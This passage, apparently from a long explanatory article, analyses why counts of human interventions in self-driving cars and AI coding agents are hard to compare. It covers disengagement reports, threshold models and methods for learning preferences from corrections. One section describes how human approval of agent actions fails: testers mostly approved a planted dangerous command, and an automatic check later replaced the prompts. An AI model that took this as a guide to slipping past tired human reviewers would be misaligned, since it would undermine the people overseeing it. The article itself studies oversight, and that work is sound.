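P(step in) = u + (1 − u − m) × Φ((L − T)/σ)

L is the loss and T the threshold. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the model by Korkmaz and Bıyık, and σ sets how gradually the probability rises. The other two numbers allow for mistakes. Even without a flaw, the driver steps in on a share u of curves, and she misses a share m of even the largest flaws. The developer looks for the four values that make the recorded decisions most likely. If T is $1, σ is 40 cents, u is 2% and m is 10%, the curve gives these probabilities:

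| Loss from the planted flaw | Chance of stepping in |
|---|---|
| $0 | 3% |
| $0.50 | 11% |
| $1.00 | 46% |
| $1.50 | 81% |
| $2.00 | 89% |
| $5.00 | 90% |

Flaws near the threshold provide the most information about it. If the driver meets the $1 flaw 50 times, chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 7 percentage points. If the developer already knows the other three numbers, this causes an error of about 8 cents in the estimate of T.

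The fit should be separate for each driver. If one driver always steps in above 50 cents and another always above $1.50, their combined record shows interventions on half of the $1 flaws, which looks like one hesitant driver with a threshold of $1.

The planted flaws should also be about as frequent as flaws in normal use, because people may judge a car that fails on every second curve differently from one that fails once a week. The developer can repeat the experiment with more frequent flaws to find out how much this matters. The developer could also repeat it with drivers having to reactivate the system after each intervention, which would show how much T rises with the effort of stepping in. Since people seem to react to losses that build up, the developer should vary both how long a flaw lasts and how large it is.

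The Yale experiment contains something similar, because half of its planned failures missed the hole by a randomly chosen distance. Researchers could plot the share of missed corrections against that distance. But participants believed that their pay depended on the number of successes, so a near miss would have cost them as much as a wide one. The plot would therefore show how large an error has to be before people notice it, not how large an error they would accept.

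## Comparing counts across systems, overseers and years

Comparing two intervention counts works only if the threshold was the same in both records. Most people who have a count have no estimate of the threshold behind it. They compare the count with another, such as last year's or a competitor's, and hope that the threshold makes no difference.

Suppose the commuter steps in on 2.3% of her trips, and her dissatisfaction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1. Her threshold is then two standard deviations above her mean dissatisfaction, but we can't work out either number from the rate. The mean could be zero and the threshold $2, or the mean could be $3 and the threshold $5. Her log would look the same in both cases, even though in the second the car costs her about $1,560 a year. More trips would give a more precise rate, but the rate depends only on the difference between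 the threshold and the mean. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of the same data can separate the explanations.

A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. The table shows four ways a driver's intervention rate could fall from 16% of trips to 2.3%.

| What changed | Mean dissatisfaction | Threshold | Standard deviation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | $1 | $2 | $1 | 16% |
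| The car got better | $0 | $2 | $1 | 2.3% |
| She became more tolerant, or stepping in became costlier | $1 | $3 | $1 | 2.3% |
| The car became more consistent | $1 | $2 | $0.50 | 2.3% |
| The car got worse and her threshold rose by $2 | $2 | $4 | $1 | 2.3% |

She is better off on average in only one of the four cases, and in the last she is worse off.

A fair comparison doesn't require anyone to know the threshold, though. If T and σ are the same in both periods, subtracting one mean from the other with the earlier formula, m = T − σz, removes T:

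m(before) − m(after) = σ × (z(after) − z(before))

If her intervention rate falls from 16% to 2.3% while her threshold T and the standard deviation σ stay the same, z rises from 1 to 2. Her mean dissatisfaction has then fallen by one standard deviation, whatever the value of T.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known comparison of intervention counts comes from self-driving cars. In 2014, California began requiring companies that tested these cars on its public roads to report their "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over. But when the California Department of Motor Vehicles later dropped the reports, its *Final Statement of Reasons* described them as covering "any deactivation of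 autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". Two companies with identical cars and drivers could therefore have filed different counts because they read the rule differently.

The reports also left out a lot of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), they excluded private roads, other states, simulations and simpler assistance systems like the commuter's. They also excluded cars under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. The department added that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

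People compared companies anyway. When the first reports came out, Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving cars aren’t ready yet* (2016) listed one disengagement per 1,244 miles for Google, one per 41 miles for the parts maker Delphi and about one per mile for its competitor Bosch. Ten years later, five days after the department's warning, an advocacy group ranked the companies in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers* (2026). It used these figures for 2025:

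| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Chance can't explain the gap between Zoox and Waymo. At Zoox's rate, Waymo would have had about 55 disengagements instead of 174. But a modest difference between their test drivers could explain it. Treat each mile as one decision, and suppose that both companies' cars produce the same bell curve of dissatisfaction. Waymo's rate then puts its drivers' threshold 3.88 standard deviations above the mean, and Zoox's rate puts it at 4.15. Drivers who tolerated about a quarter of a standard deviation more would have cut the count by two thirds. (Nobody should trust a bell curve this far from its center, and if large losses are more common than it implies, the drivers would have to differ by more.)

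Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog treats this as a sign of unproven technology. It may be, but harder test roads or more cautious drivers would also lower the figure.

Google told the state in its first report that its "objective is not to minimize disengagements", because its engineers learned from them. It also simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not taken over. 9to5Google, a technology news site, reports that the car would have touched something in 13 of 69 cases, including traffic cones in two of them.

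In *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017), Waymo, formerly Google's project, described a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per 1,000 miles as a "four-fold improvement". Waymo explained in the same post that it set its thresholds for disengaging conservatively to collect more examples to learn from. The thresholds were therefore partly the company's choice, and readers could attribute the whole fall to the car only if they knew the thresholds had stayed the same.

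In 2018, Waymo's distance between disengagements roughly doubled again, to 11,000 miles. Techwire's *Autopilot vehicle safety improving but hiccups remain* reports that Waymo said the lower rate showed its cars were getting better. Waymo later changed its position. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, a survey of the companies' objections by the law firm Fenwick, quotes a Waymo tweet saying that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

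Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Waymo's competitor Cruise, raised similar doubts in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists, and that the reports led companies to test on easier roads. The companies had an interest in discrediting a measure that could embarrass them, but Waymo objected to it even though it had made Waymo look good.

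Waymo's cars certainly improved over these years. By September 2025 they were making over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), which is better evidence of the improvement than the disengagement rate.

**The incentive for test drivers.** A post on the blog Safe Autonomy argues that publishing intervention counts could make testing more dangerous. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble gets a worse figure than one that tells them to wait longer. If investors watch the figure, managers will feel pressure to discourage takeovers in borderline cases. The post imagines a test car about to run a red light late at night. The driver sees no cross traffic, remembers the company's numbers and lets the car go through,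 so no intervention is logged.

A company can also improve its figure after the drive by reporting a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. That rule reasonably excludes a case where the car would have passed 20 feet from a pedestrian, but it also excludes one where the car would have passed one inch away.

The examples are hypothetical, and the post doesn't accuse any company of doing these things on purpose. But the bell-curve model leaves out a problem that the post identifies. Once someone rewards a low count, the company can raise the overseer's threshold with an instruction, so the threshold is no longer a fixed property of the overseer. A company's disengagements can also rise while it makes good progress, for example in the week it starts testing in the rain.

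### What California requires now

New rules took effect on April 28, 2026, and ended the disengagement reports because, according to the California DMV, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead. Monthly reports began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30.

| Type of permit | Reports required, besides collisions and miles |
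|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Takeovers after system failures; hard braking |
| Testing without a driver | Immobilizations; hard braking |
| Deployment | Immobilizations; for cars that rely on a person as backup, takeovers after system failures |

A system failure is a malfunction or degradation that keeps the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. An immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue unless a person drives or retrieves it. Police officers can also issue notices when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law, and companies must pass these notices on to the department.

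The regulations that the California DMV adopted remove one of the loopholes that Safe Autonomy described. A company must now report a takeover after a system failure, whatever its simulations predict. But the failure appears in this report only if the driver takes over, so some of the old incentive to let a failing car carry on remains. The report also excludes precautionary and courtesy takeovers, which makes it more useful for studying malfunctions and less useful for studying what drivers prefer.

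Hard braking is easier to compare, because no person decides whether it counts. On roads with a limit of at least 35 miles per hour, a company must report any braking that exceeds 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second. This threshold is the same for every company and every year. But a car that brakes at 4 meters per second squared at every junction may annoy its passengers daily without producing an entry, and some of the reported braking will be what a passenger would want, such as when a child runs into the road.

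Events in November 2026 showed that the old test figures were of little use for judging cars in service. Consumer Watchdog had noted that Waymo's disengagement rate improved in 2025. On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The disengagement reports had never covered deployed cars with nobody at the wheel, which have no test driver to take over.

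### Grading each takeover

A raw count gives the same weight to a near crash and a needless tap on the brake. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, graded each takeover instead. Over four days in September 2025 they ran a Volkswagen van with Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a suburban route of up to 9.9 km. In 26 rides covering 236 km, people took over 30 times, or about once every 8 km. An expert then went through the recordings and assigned each takeover to one of five levels:

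- **Critical safety failure:** an accident was highly probable without the takeover. Twice, the computer lost its connection to the van while steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road.
- **Precautionary:** the van misbehaved for a short time but would probably have recovered by itself.
- **Regulatory violation:** the van was about to break a traffic rule without endangering anyone. Three times it failed to recognize a red light.
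- **Operational deadlock:** the van had stopped safely but couldn't continue. This happened six times behind vehicles parked in its lane.
- **False positive:** the van was driving safely and legally, and the takeover was unnecessary.

Six of the 30 takeovers were false positives. In five of them, the van was approaching an object it had already detected, and in the other, the stop line at a traffic light. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to the safety driver's lack of trust. With a more trusting driver, the same software on the same roads might have had 24 takeovers, which would have looked like a 20% improvement.

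The grades restore some of the information the count loses. They distinguish a van that often gets stuck from one that often nearly crashes, even if both have 30 takeovers. They also show how many takeovers reflect the driver's caution rather than a fault in the software, which helps when two test teams have different drivers. But the levels are categories without a common scale, so they can't be used to calculate how many deadlocks are as bad as one near crash. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the grading is subjective and suggest adding objective measures such as the time left before a collision.

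They graded only takeovers, so the grades contain no information about the rest of the driving. Nobody took over in six of the 26 rides. The van may have driven well on those rides, or it may have braked late at every junction without alarming the driver enough to take over.

The false-positive level can even discard information about preferences. It includes takeovers made out of "subjective discomfort", as long as the van was driving safely and legally. If the commuter brakes because her car approaches a parked truck faster than she likes, an annotator would call the takeover unnecessary. That label is sensible for a regulator concerned with crashes, but it discards a complaint that matters to a developer who wants to know how she likes the car to drive. The recordings can't show whether the van's driver disliked the approach or feared that the van hadn't seen the object. Seegert and colleagues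 recommend interviewing drivers or having them record short comments when they take over, much as the Porsche commuters did.

### Interruptions of coding agents

Comparisons between users of software agents have the same problem. In a 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. The Decoder, a news site, reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and that this share also grows with experience.

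Several things could explain why people who trust an agent more would interrupt it more often. A user who approves every action can object by refusing a request, while a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt. Both could object equally often, but more of the second user's objections would be counted as interruptions. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or recognize sooner when it is going wrong. They may also differ from new users because people who disliked the agent might have given up after ten sessions.

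Measuring interruptions per turn could also explain the rise. An agent that works for longer in each turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting one turn, then at the same rate per minute they have a 9% chance of interrupting a turn 1.84 times as long. Longer turns would then account for the whole increase, with no change in the agent's quality or the user's threshold. Measuring interruptions per minute of work would show whether this is the case.

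The growth in automatic approval is also ambiguous. It may reflect increasing trust, but Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time of the study, and Anthropic notes that some users may simply have been adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learned the product.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study, explains that people stepped in less because the AI got better, and adds that even these demanding users "started letting go". The second point is a separate explanation, a higher threshold for intervening. The doubled success rate is good evidence that the agent improved, because it doesn't depend on how often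 people intervened, but it doesn't show how much of the 39% fall in interventions the improvement caused.

### Approvals and the agent's interface

A user can also intervene by refusing an agent's request for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The product's rejection rate is therefore 3% or 39%, depending on which kind of request an analyst counts.

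Plans may have more wrong with them than single commands, most of which are harmless. Rejecting a plan is also a better use of the user's effort, since one objection can prevent an hour of misdirected work. Or users may read plans but approve commands without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic tested how closely people read approval requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

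The 97% figure is poor evidence that users are satisfied with what they approve, because far more testers should have caught the command if most approvals reflected careful reading. The decline within a session matters even more for comparing counts. The refusal rate for the planted commands fell by about 70% during the session, although the commands didn't become safer. An analyst who saw only the refusals could have concluded that the agent had improved.

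The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users and may have paid less attention. Some of the decline may also come from differences between testers, if those who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

That replacement makes older and newer counts hard to compare. On August 14, 2026, the automatic check became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. It lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, usually without involving the user. A company that counted its programmers' refusals in July and September would probably find far fewer in September, even if the agent proposed the same actions. Even before the change, many requests never reached the user. By June 2026, about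 half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Anthropic also graded the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, whether or not the user had objected. A language model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This grading can reveal harm that doesn't appear in an intervention log, but only in flagged sessions. Users also chose which mode to work in, so differences in their tasks and habits could account for part of the gap.

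### A checklist for a fair comparison

Suppose the maker of the commuter's car wants to know whether this year's software is better than last year's. The simplest approach is to compare the two years' logs, but the roads, the drivers and the controls may all have changed. A fair test would meet these conditions:

1. **Same tasks.** Both versions drive the same routes in similar traffic and weather. If only old logs are available, the analyst compares trips on roads that appear in both. For coding agents, both versions get the same assignments, and the analyst reports interruptions per minute of work as well as per turn.
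2. **Same overseers, at the same time.** Each driver uses both versions, in random order and without knowing which is which. The maker has to run last year's software again for this, because a driver's threshold may have changed since she first used it. Half the drivers start with each version, since a good or bad first impression can affect how they treat the other.
3. **Same interface.** The pedals, the warnings and the effort of switching the system back on are identical. For an agent, so are the approval settings and the kinds of action that need permission.
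4. **Same instructions.** Drivers hear the same explanation of when to step in, and nobody rewards them or their managers for a low count. The analyst applies one definition of an intervention to both logs.
5. **Planted flaws.** The same few faults, of known size, appear at intervals in both versions, to show whether the drivers' thresholds or attention have drifted.

The last condition is most useful when the others fail. Suppose the maker can't rerun the old software but planted the same 100 flaws in each year's trips. If drivers corrected 50 of them last year and 48 this year, their thresholds have probably changed little, and a fall in the ordinary intervention rate is more likely to come from the car or the roads. If they corrected only 20 this year, they have become more tolerant or less attentive, and that change may explain some or all of the fall. The planted flaws have to resemble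 the faults drivers meet in normal use, because a driver who has learned to put up with slow curves may still brake as early as before for a truck.

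## Recovering the graded preferences

Even a fair comparison of two intervention counts can't show how much the commuter prefers taking a curve at 78 km/h to taking it at 70, because she doesn't intervene at either speed. The easiest way to learn more is to analyze the whole log, including the stretches where she did nothing. A developer can also make it easier or harder for her to step in, or ask her about trips she didn't interrupt.

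### Labeling the whole drive

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), the method of Spencer and colleagues, uses every step of the log. The robot drives until the expert takes over, the expert brings it back, and the algorithm then sorts the steps under three labels:

- **Good enough:** the robot's driving up to shortly before the takeover.
- **Bad:** the robot's last steps before the takeover. For their model car, Spencer and colleagues used the last 15. If the expert needs time to rescue the car, the start of the correction can count as bad too.
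- **Corrective:** everything the expert did while in control.

Each label becomes a constraint on a score C, where lower is better and B is a fixed bound:

good enough: C(s, a) ≤ B

bad: C(s, a) > B

corrective: C(s, expert's action) < C(s, any other action)

A violation adds a penalty equal to its size. With B at 0, a good-enough action that scores 0.3 adds 0.3, while one that scores −0.2 or −5 adds nothing. After each round, the algorithm pools the new labels with all the earlier ones and searches for the scores that minimize the total penalty. The robot then drives again, always choosing the action with the lowest score.

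The first two constraints determine only the boundary where the score crosses B, called a level set. Wang and colleagues describe the moment of takeover in EIL as a threshold on the person's tolerance for error, and the boundary is an estimate of that threshold.

The labels don't determine the order of the actions on the good side of the boundary. Suppose the commuter lets her car take a curve at 70 or 78 km/h but steps in at 50. Scores of −2 for 78, −1 for 70 and 1 for 50 satisfy the constraints, and with these the car would choose 78. Swapping the scores for 70 and 78 also satisfies the constraints, but the car would then choose 70. Neither set of scores adds any penalty, and a thousand more drives with the same labels wouldn't favor one over the other. Spencer and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets close to the lowest penalty possible for the type of score it uses, but a car that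 takes every curve at 70 can also have the lowest penalty.

The third constraint ranks actions only in situations where the expert had taken over. Elsewhere, the ranking comes from the form of the score, which for the model car was a weighted sum of a few features, including the distance to the nearest obstacle. If near-collisions lead the algorithm to penalize closeness, the score will also rank passing a wall at 60 cm above passing it at 40 cm, although the expert never objected to either. That ranking may match the expert's preference, but the log contains no evidence for it.

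The model car's results fit this account. HG-DAgger, which learns from corrections alone, needed even less expert control than EIL to take a corner without collisions (223 steps instead of 311), but it steered more jerkily. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver. The expert was told to intervene over jerky steering as well as likely collisions, so the undisturbed stretches contained information about smoothness. The instructions didn't specify a distance from obstacles, and the EIL car stayed only 40 cm away on average, compared with 68 cm for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues draw no conclusion from these distances. The expert may not have minded the smaller gap, but EIL could not have learned that preference if they did.

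Some labels will also be wrong. If a person waits 30 steps for a stalled robot to recover, a rule that marks only the last 15 as bad will label the first half of the stall good enough. The expert's consistency also matters. In one test, where the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice overseer to have a similar effect.

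### Fitting a model of the decision

In EIL, inaction shows only that the loss was below the threshold. Korkmaz and Bıyık try to infer more from it with MILE, which models the probability of intervention as rising gradually with the expected loss. Inaction therefore implies that a large loss is very unlikely and a medium one somewhat unlikely.

MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which should come to match what the overseer would do. The other predicts what the overseer expects the robot to do. MILE doesn't need a third network for action values, because it assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to e raised to its value. The difference in value between two actions is then the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities:

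Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π(a | s) − ln π(a′ | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the overseer would choose action a in situation s. For every recorded step, the algorithm calculates the probability of an intervention and adjusts both networks so that it better matches whether the overseer intervened. Where the overseer took over, the algorithm also adjusts the policy to make their actions more probable. After training, the robot keeps only the policy.

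Suppose the networks currently imply that the commuter wants to take a curve at 80 km/h, expects the car to take it at 70, and has a 20% chance of stepping in. She does nothing. The algorithm can lower the 20% by moving her preferred speed toward 70, which means she likes the car's driving, or by moving her expectation toward 80, which means she misjudged what the car was about to do. That step of the log contains no evidence for one explanation over the other.

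MILE works well for training robots. In four simulated tasks, with at most 15 episodes of supervision, it matched or outperformed each of the five methods it was compared with. In a longer test on two of the tasks, it reached the success rate of the policy that was correcting it after ten rounds of one episode each, and then exceeded it. A real robot arm that was initially unable to fit a block through a hole succeeded 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts. In the study with ten people, most rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

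These results are weaker evidence that MILE recovers graded preferences. In the simulations, the overseers used MILE's formula to decide when to step in, so the method's main assumption was true by design. In addition, most of the tests measured how often the robot completed its task, and a robot can complete a task in ways its user likes more or less.

Any amounts such a model recovers depend on its assumptions about the decision. Suppose the commuter steps in at 16% of the bends on her route and 2.3% of the merges. The table shows how large the car's typical loss would have to be in each place for different values of the effort c and the standard deviation σ, which Korkmaz and Bıyık set by hand for each task.

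| Assumed c | Assumed σ | Implied loss at a bend | Implied loss at a merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| $1 | $0.25 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| $2 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $1.00 |

All three rows fit the log equally well, so the merges could be perfect or could cost her $1 each. The bends are worse than the merges in every row, so the order is more reliable than the amounts, provided that stepping in is equally easy in both places and she trusts the car equally in both. If she never steps in at either, the order is lost too. A developer who has measured her response to planted flaws can use the measured values of c and σ to get meaningful amounts.

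### Comparing a correction with what it replaced

When the commuter brakes because the car is approaching a truck too fast, she shows that she prefers braking to what the car was doing. Cai and colleagues' Predictive Preference Learning gets several such preferences from each correction. The screen shows where the car will be over the next second if it repeats its current action, and the person takes over if that path looks bad. The algorithm assumes that the person would prefer the same correction at each of the next few predicted positions. It trains the policy to give the person's action a higher probability than the car's at all of these positions, and to copy the person's actions where they took over.

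With a real person supervising a simulated car, this policy reached its destination in 76% of test drives after 10,000 training steps, compared with 46% for the next best method and 1% for EIL. With a simulated expert, the success rate was 81% using both copying and preferences, 42% using copying alone, and 4% using preferences alone. The algorithm did best when it extended each correction over four predicted positions, or 0.4 seconds. Extending corrections further made more of the preferences wrong, because the person would have done something else by then.

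The method also assumes that the person's correction is right. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that about 30% of the corrections in their study moved the robot further from finishing its task. In other cases, the person may have been doing the task another way, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A preference pair built from such a correction would wrongly label the robot's approach as worse.

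Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the time before the correction. Their data are 876 corrections from the 120 people who supervised the robot arm at Yale. They build one set of pairs by assuming that people prefer the corrected path to the one the robot had planned, and compare the two paths at 30 points. For the other set, they assume that the person likes the robot's behavior steadily less until they step in, so each moment ranks above the next.

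Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the learned values could identify where the robot should put the object and predict how soon the person would intervene. Pairs from after the intervention were especially good for finding the target, and pairs from before it gave the best predictions of timing, with an average error of just under a second. Combining both kinds of pairs beat a version of MILE they had adapted for the comparison. The adapted MILE also got worse at finding the target for people whose corrections weren't in its training data, while the combination did not.

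Unlike EIL, this method ranks behavior inside the tolerated range, because it orders moments before the person intervened. But the ranking comes from assuming a steady decline. The tests support that assumption as a way to predict timing, but they don't show that people liked each moment better than the next. The data also include only runs that ended in a correction, so there are no pairs to learn from if the commuter never touches the pedals.

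### Changing the cost of stepping in

A single intervention rate shows how often the loss exceeds one threshold. A developer who can move the threshold can measure the rate at several settings and see how the losses are distributed, including the small ones.

Suppose stepping in costs the commuter $1 in effort. Before each trip, the screen shows a randomly chosen amount that she will receive or pay if she steps in on that trip. If she receives 50 cents, her threshold falls to 50 cents. If she pays $1, it rises to $2. Because the amounts are random, the trips at each threshold have a similar mix of traffic and weather. The developer then plots the intervention rate against the threshold, and the area under that curve is her mean loss:

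E[L] = ∫ P(L > t) dt, from t = 0 upward

On a trip with a loss of $1.30, she would step in at every threshold from zero up to $1.30 and at none above it, so the range of thresholds at which she steps in is exactly as wide as the loss. The average width of this range over all trips is therefore her mean loss, and it is also the area under the curve.

The table gives an example, with straight lines between the measured points.

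| Threshold | Intervention rate | Area up to the next threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $0.225 |
| $0.50 | 30% | $0.105 |
| $1 | 12% | $0.075 |
| $2 | 3% | $0.035 |
| $4 | 0.5% | |

The first area is the average of 60% and 30%, multiplied by 50 cents. The four areas add up to a mean loss of about 44 cents per trip, or $229 a year at ten trips a week.

Most of this would not appear in the log of a driver whose threshold is $2. The area up to $2 is 40.5 cents. Of that, 6 cents is the first $2 of loss on the 3% of trips that lose more than $2. The other 34.5 cents, 78% of the total area, comes from trips on which the driver would do nothing.

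The straight lines are a guess. Because the true curve can only fall as the threshold rises, the measured rates alone put the area between 25 and 63 cents, and extra thresholds below $1 would narrow that range the most. The calculation also counts every loss above $4 as $4. If the 0.5% of trips with larger losses averaged $100 each, they would add another 48 cents. An ordinary intervention log is a good source for those trips, because the driver will nearly always step in if she can, and there are few enough to examine one by one.

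To set a threshold of zero, the developer has to know what stepping in costs her, and she can learn this from the same experiment. Once the payment is larger than her cost, she gains by stepping in even when the car drives perfectly, so the intervention rate should jump to nearly 100%. The payment at which it jumps is her intervention cost. In the example, the rate just before the jump is 60%, so 40% of trips have no loss.

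Charging a driver for braking in real traffic could make her hesitate in an emergency. The developer should run the experiment in a simulator, or charge only for comfort adjustments, such as changing the set speed, and not for using the pedals. Money may also affect more than the threshold. A driver who is paid for each intervention may start looking for faults, and one who is charged may see the charge as a fine and stop intervening altogether.

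The method also measures the loss she expects when she decides. The area still equals her mean loss if her expectations are right on average, but it is too small if she trusts the car too much. Losses she can't prevent, like the spilled coffee, add nothing to the curve.

### Complaints that people volunteer

Tapping a complaint button on the steering wheel would take far less effort than stepping in, but it wouldn't improve the trip she is on. It helps her only if the company reads the complaint and improves the car. Suppose she values the effort of a tap at 5 cents and thinks it has a 1% chance of fixing a flaw for her next 100 trips. Her expected benefit equals the loss from one trip, so she taps if the flaw costs her more than 5 cents per trip. If she puts the chance at 0.1%, her threshold is 50 cents. If she thinks nobody reads the complaints, she has no reason to tap, however badly the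 car drives. Volunteered feedback therefore has its own threshold, which depends on both the effort and what people expect the feedback to achieve.

Users of AI systems rarely give explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) uses data from 372 Google developers whose coding assistant had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In nine weeks, they rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of their conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to the developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

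In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that users pressed the dislike button 65 times in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, or about once in 600 sessions. Users also typed 199 complaints, repeated requests 10,337 times and rephrased requests 4,773 times. A repeated request doesn't always mean that the first answer was bad, but a typed complaint is hard to misread, and complaints were about three times as common as dislikes. One likely reason is that a complaint can get the user a better answer right away, while pressing the button, as Hong and colleagues note, does almost nothing for the task at hand.

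Other users leave without commenting. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), some said they give up on a task if the AI hasn't got it working within 15 to 20 minutes. Satisfied users often leave silently too. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, because people tend to end the conversation once they have what they need. A conversation that stops without comment may therefore have gone very well or very badly.

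Collecting more volunteered complaints doesn't solve the problem, because people complain more often about some trips than others. Suppose 900 of the commuter's trips cost her 10 cents each and another 100 cost her 90 cents each. If she complains about 1% of the 10-cent trips and 20% of the 90-cent trips, she makes 9 and 20 complaints respectively. The trips she complained about cost her an average of 65 cents, while all her trips cost an average of 18 cents. With ten times as many trips, the average for the ones she complained about would still be 65 cents.

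Software can find some of the dissatisfaction that users don't report. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the tone of each developer's next message. It found a positive or negative tone after about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a thumb rating. Nearly all of these messages were negative. In a check of 150 messages, the model's judgments matched human readers' 75% of the time.

Hong and colleagues asked 26 language models to predict from a conversation whether the user had reacted well or badly. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized 89% of the good reactions but only 62% of the bad ones, and all 26 models were too optimistic. A model they trained on user reactions recognized 72% of the bad ones. But these reactions came from users whose actions showed their opinion, so it is uncertain whether a model trained on them can also recognize the mild dissatisfaction of users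 who do nothing.

### Ratings of randomly chosen trips

The developer can avoid this selection by choosing the trips. After a random sample of trips without an intervention, the car asks the commuter how much she would have paid to have it drive her way. The standard error of the average, which is the typical size of its chance error, is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of their number. With 100 ratings and a standard deviation of 50 cents, this is

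$0.50 / √100 = $0.05

Her true mean is then probably within about 10 cents of the average rating, while 10,000 trips without an intervention left a range from zero to $1.03. If she takes ten trips a week and is asked after every fifth, she would give about 100 ratings in a year.

Ratings are also more efficient than varying the cost of stepping in. In the example with five thresholds, losses have a standard deviation of about 68 cents if those above $4 are counted as $4. A hundred ratings would therefore give a standard error of about 7 cents, and the experiment that varies the cost would need roughly 215 trips to match that precision.

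The sample stays random only if people answer. Suppose she answers 86 of 100 questions, and her answers average 30 cents. She didn't step in on the other 14 trips, so if she could have prevented any large loss, each of them cost her between zero and $1. The mean for all 100 trips is then between 26 and 40 cents. If she answers only five questions, with the same average, the mean could be anywhere from 2 to 97 cents. The star ratings on the coding platform covered about 5% of interactions.

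High response rates are possible when people have agreed to take part in a study. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 people used an AI agent for genetic analysis and gave feedback on their completed analyses. They submitted 96 responses for 111 conversations, or 86.5%, and the lowest rate for any participant was 67%. Since one analysis could take several conversations, the share of analyses that received feedback may have been higher. A developer may therefore learn more by paying a few dozen drivers to give feedback than by putting a feedback button in every car.

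Ratings have errors too. People may name a sum that they wouldn't really pay, so the developer can measure some drivers' losses with the two-button test and compare the results with their ratings. A driver who knows that a question is coming may also notice faults she would otherwise have missed, so the car can wait until after the trip to ask, without warning her beforehand.

The developer still needs the intervention log for the trips on which she stepped in. Suppose there were 20 of these in 1,000, and interviews show that they cost her $3 each on average, including the effort of stepping in. The sampled ratings put the other 980 trips at 30 cents each. Her mean loss per trip is

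0.98 × $0.30 + 0.02 × $3 = $0.35

About five sixths of this comes from trips with no entry in the log.

### Comparing two trips at a time

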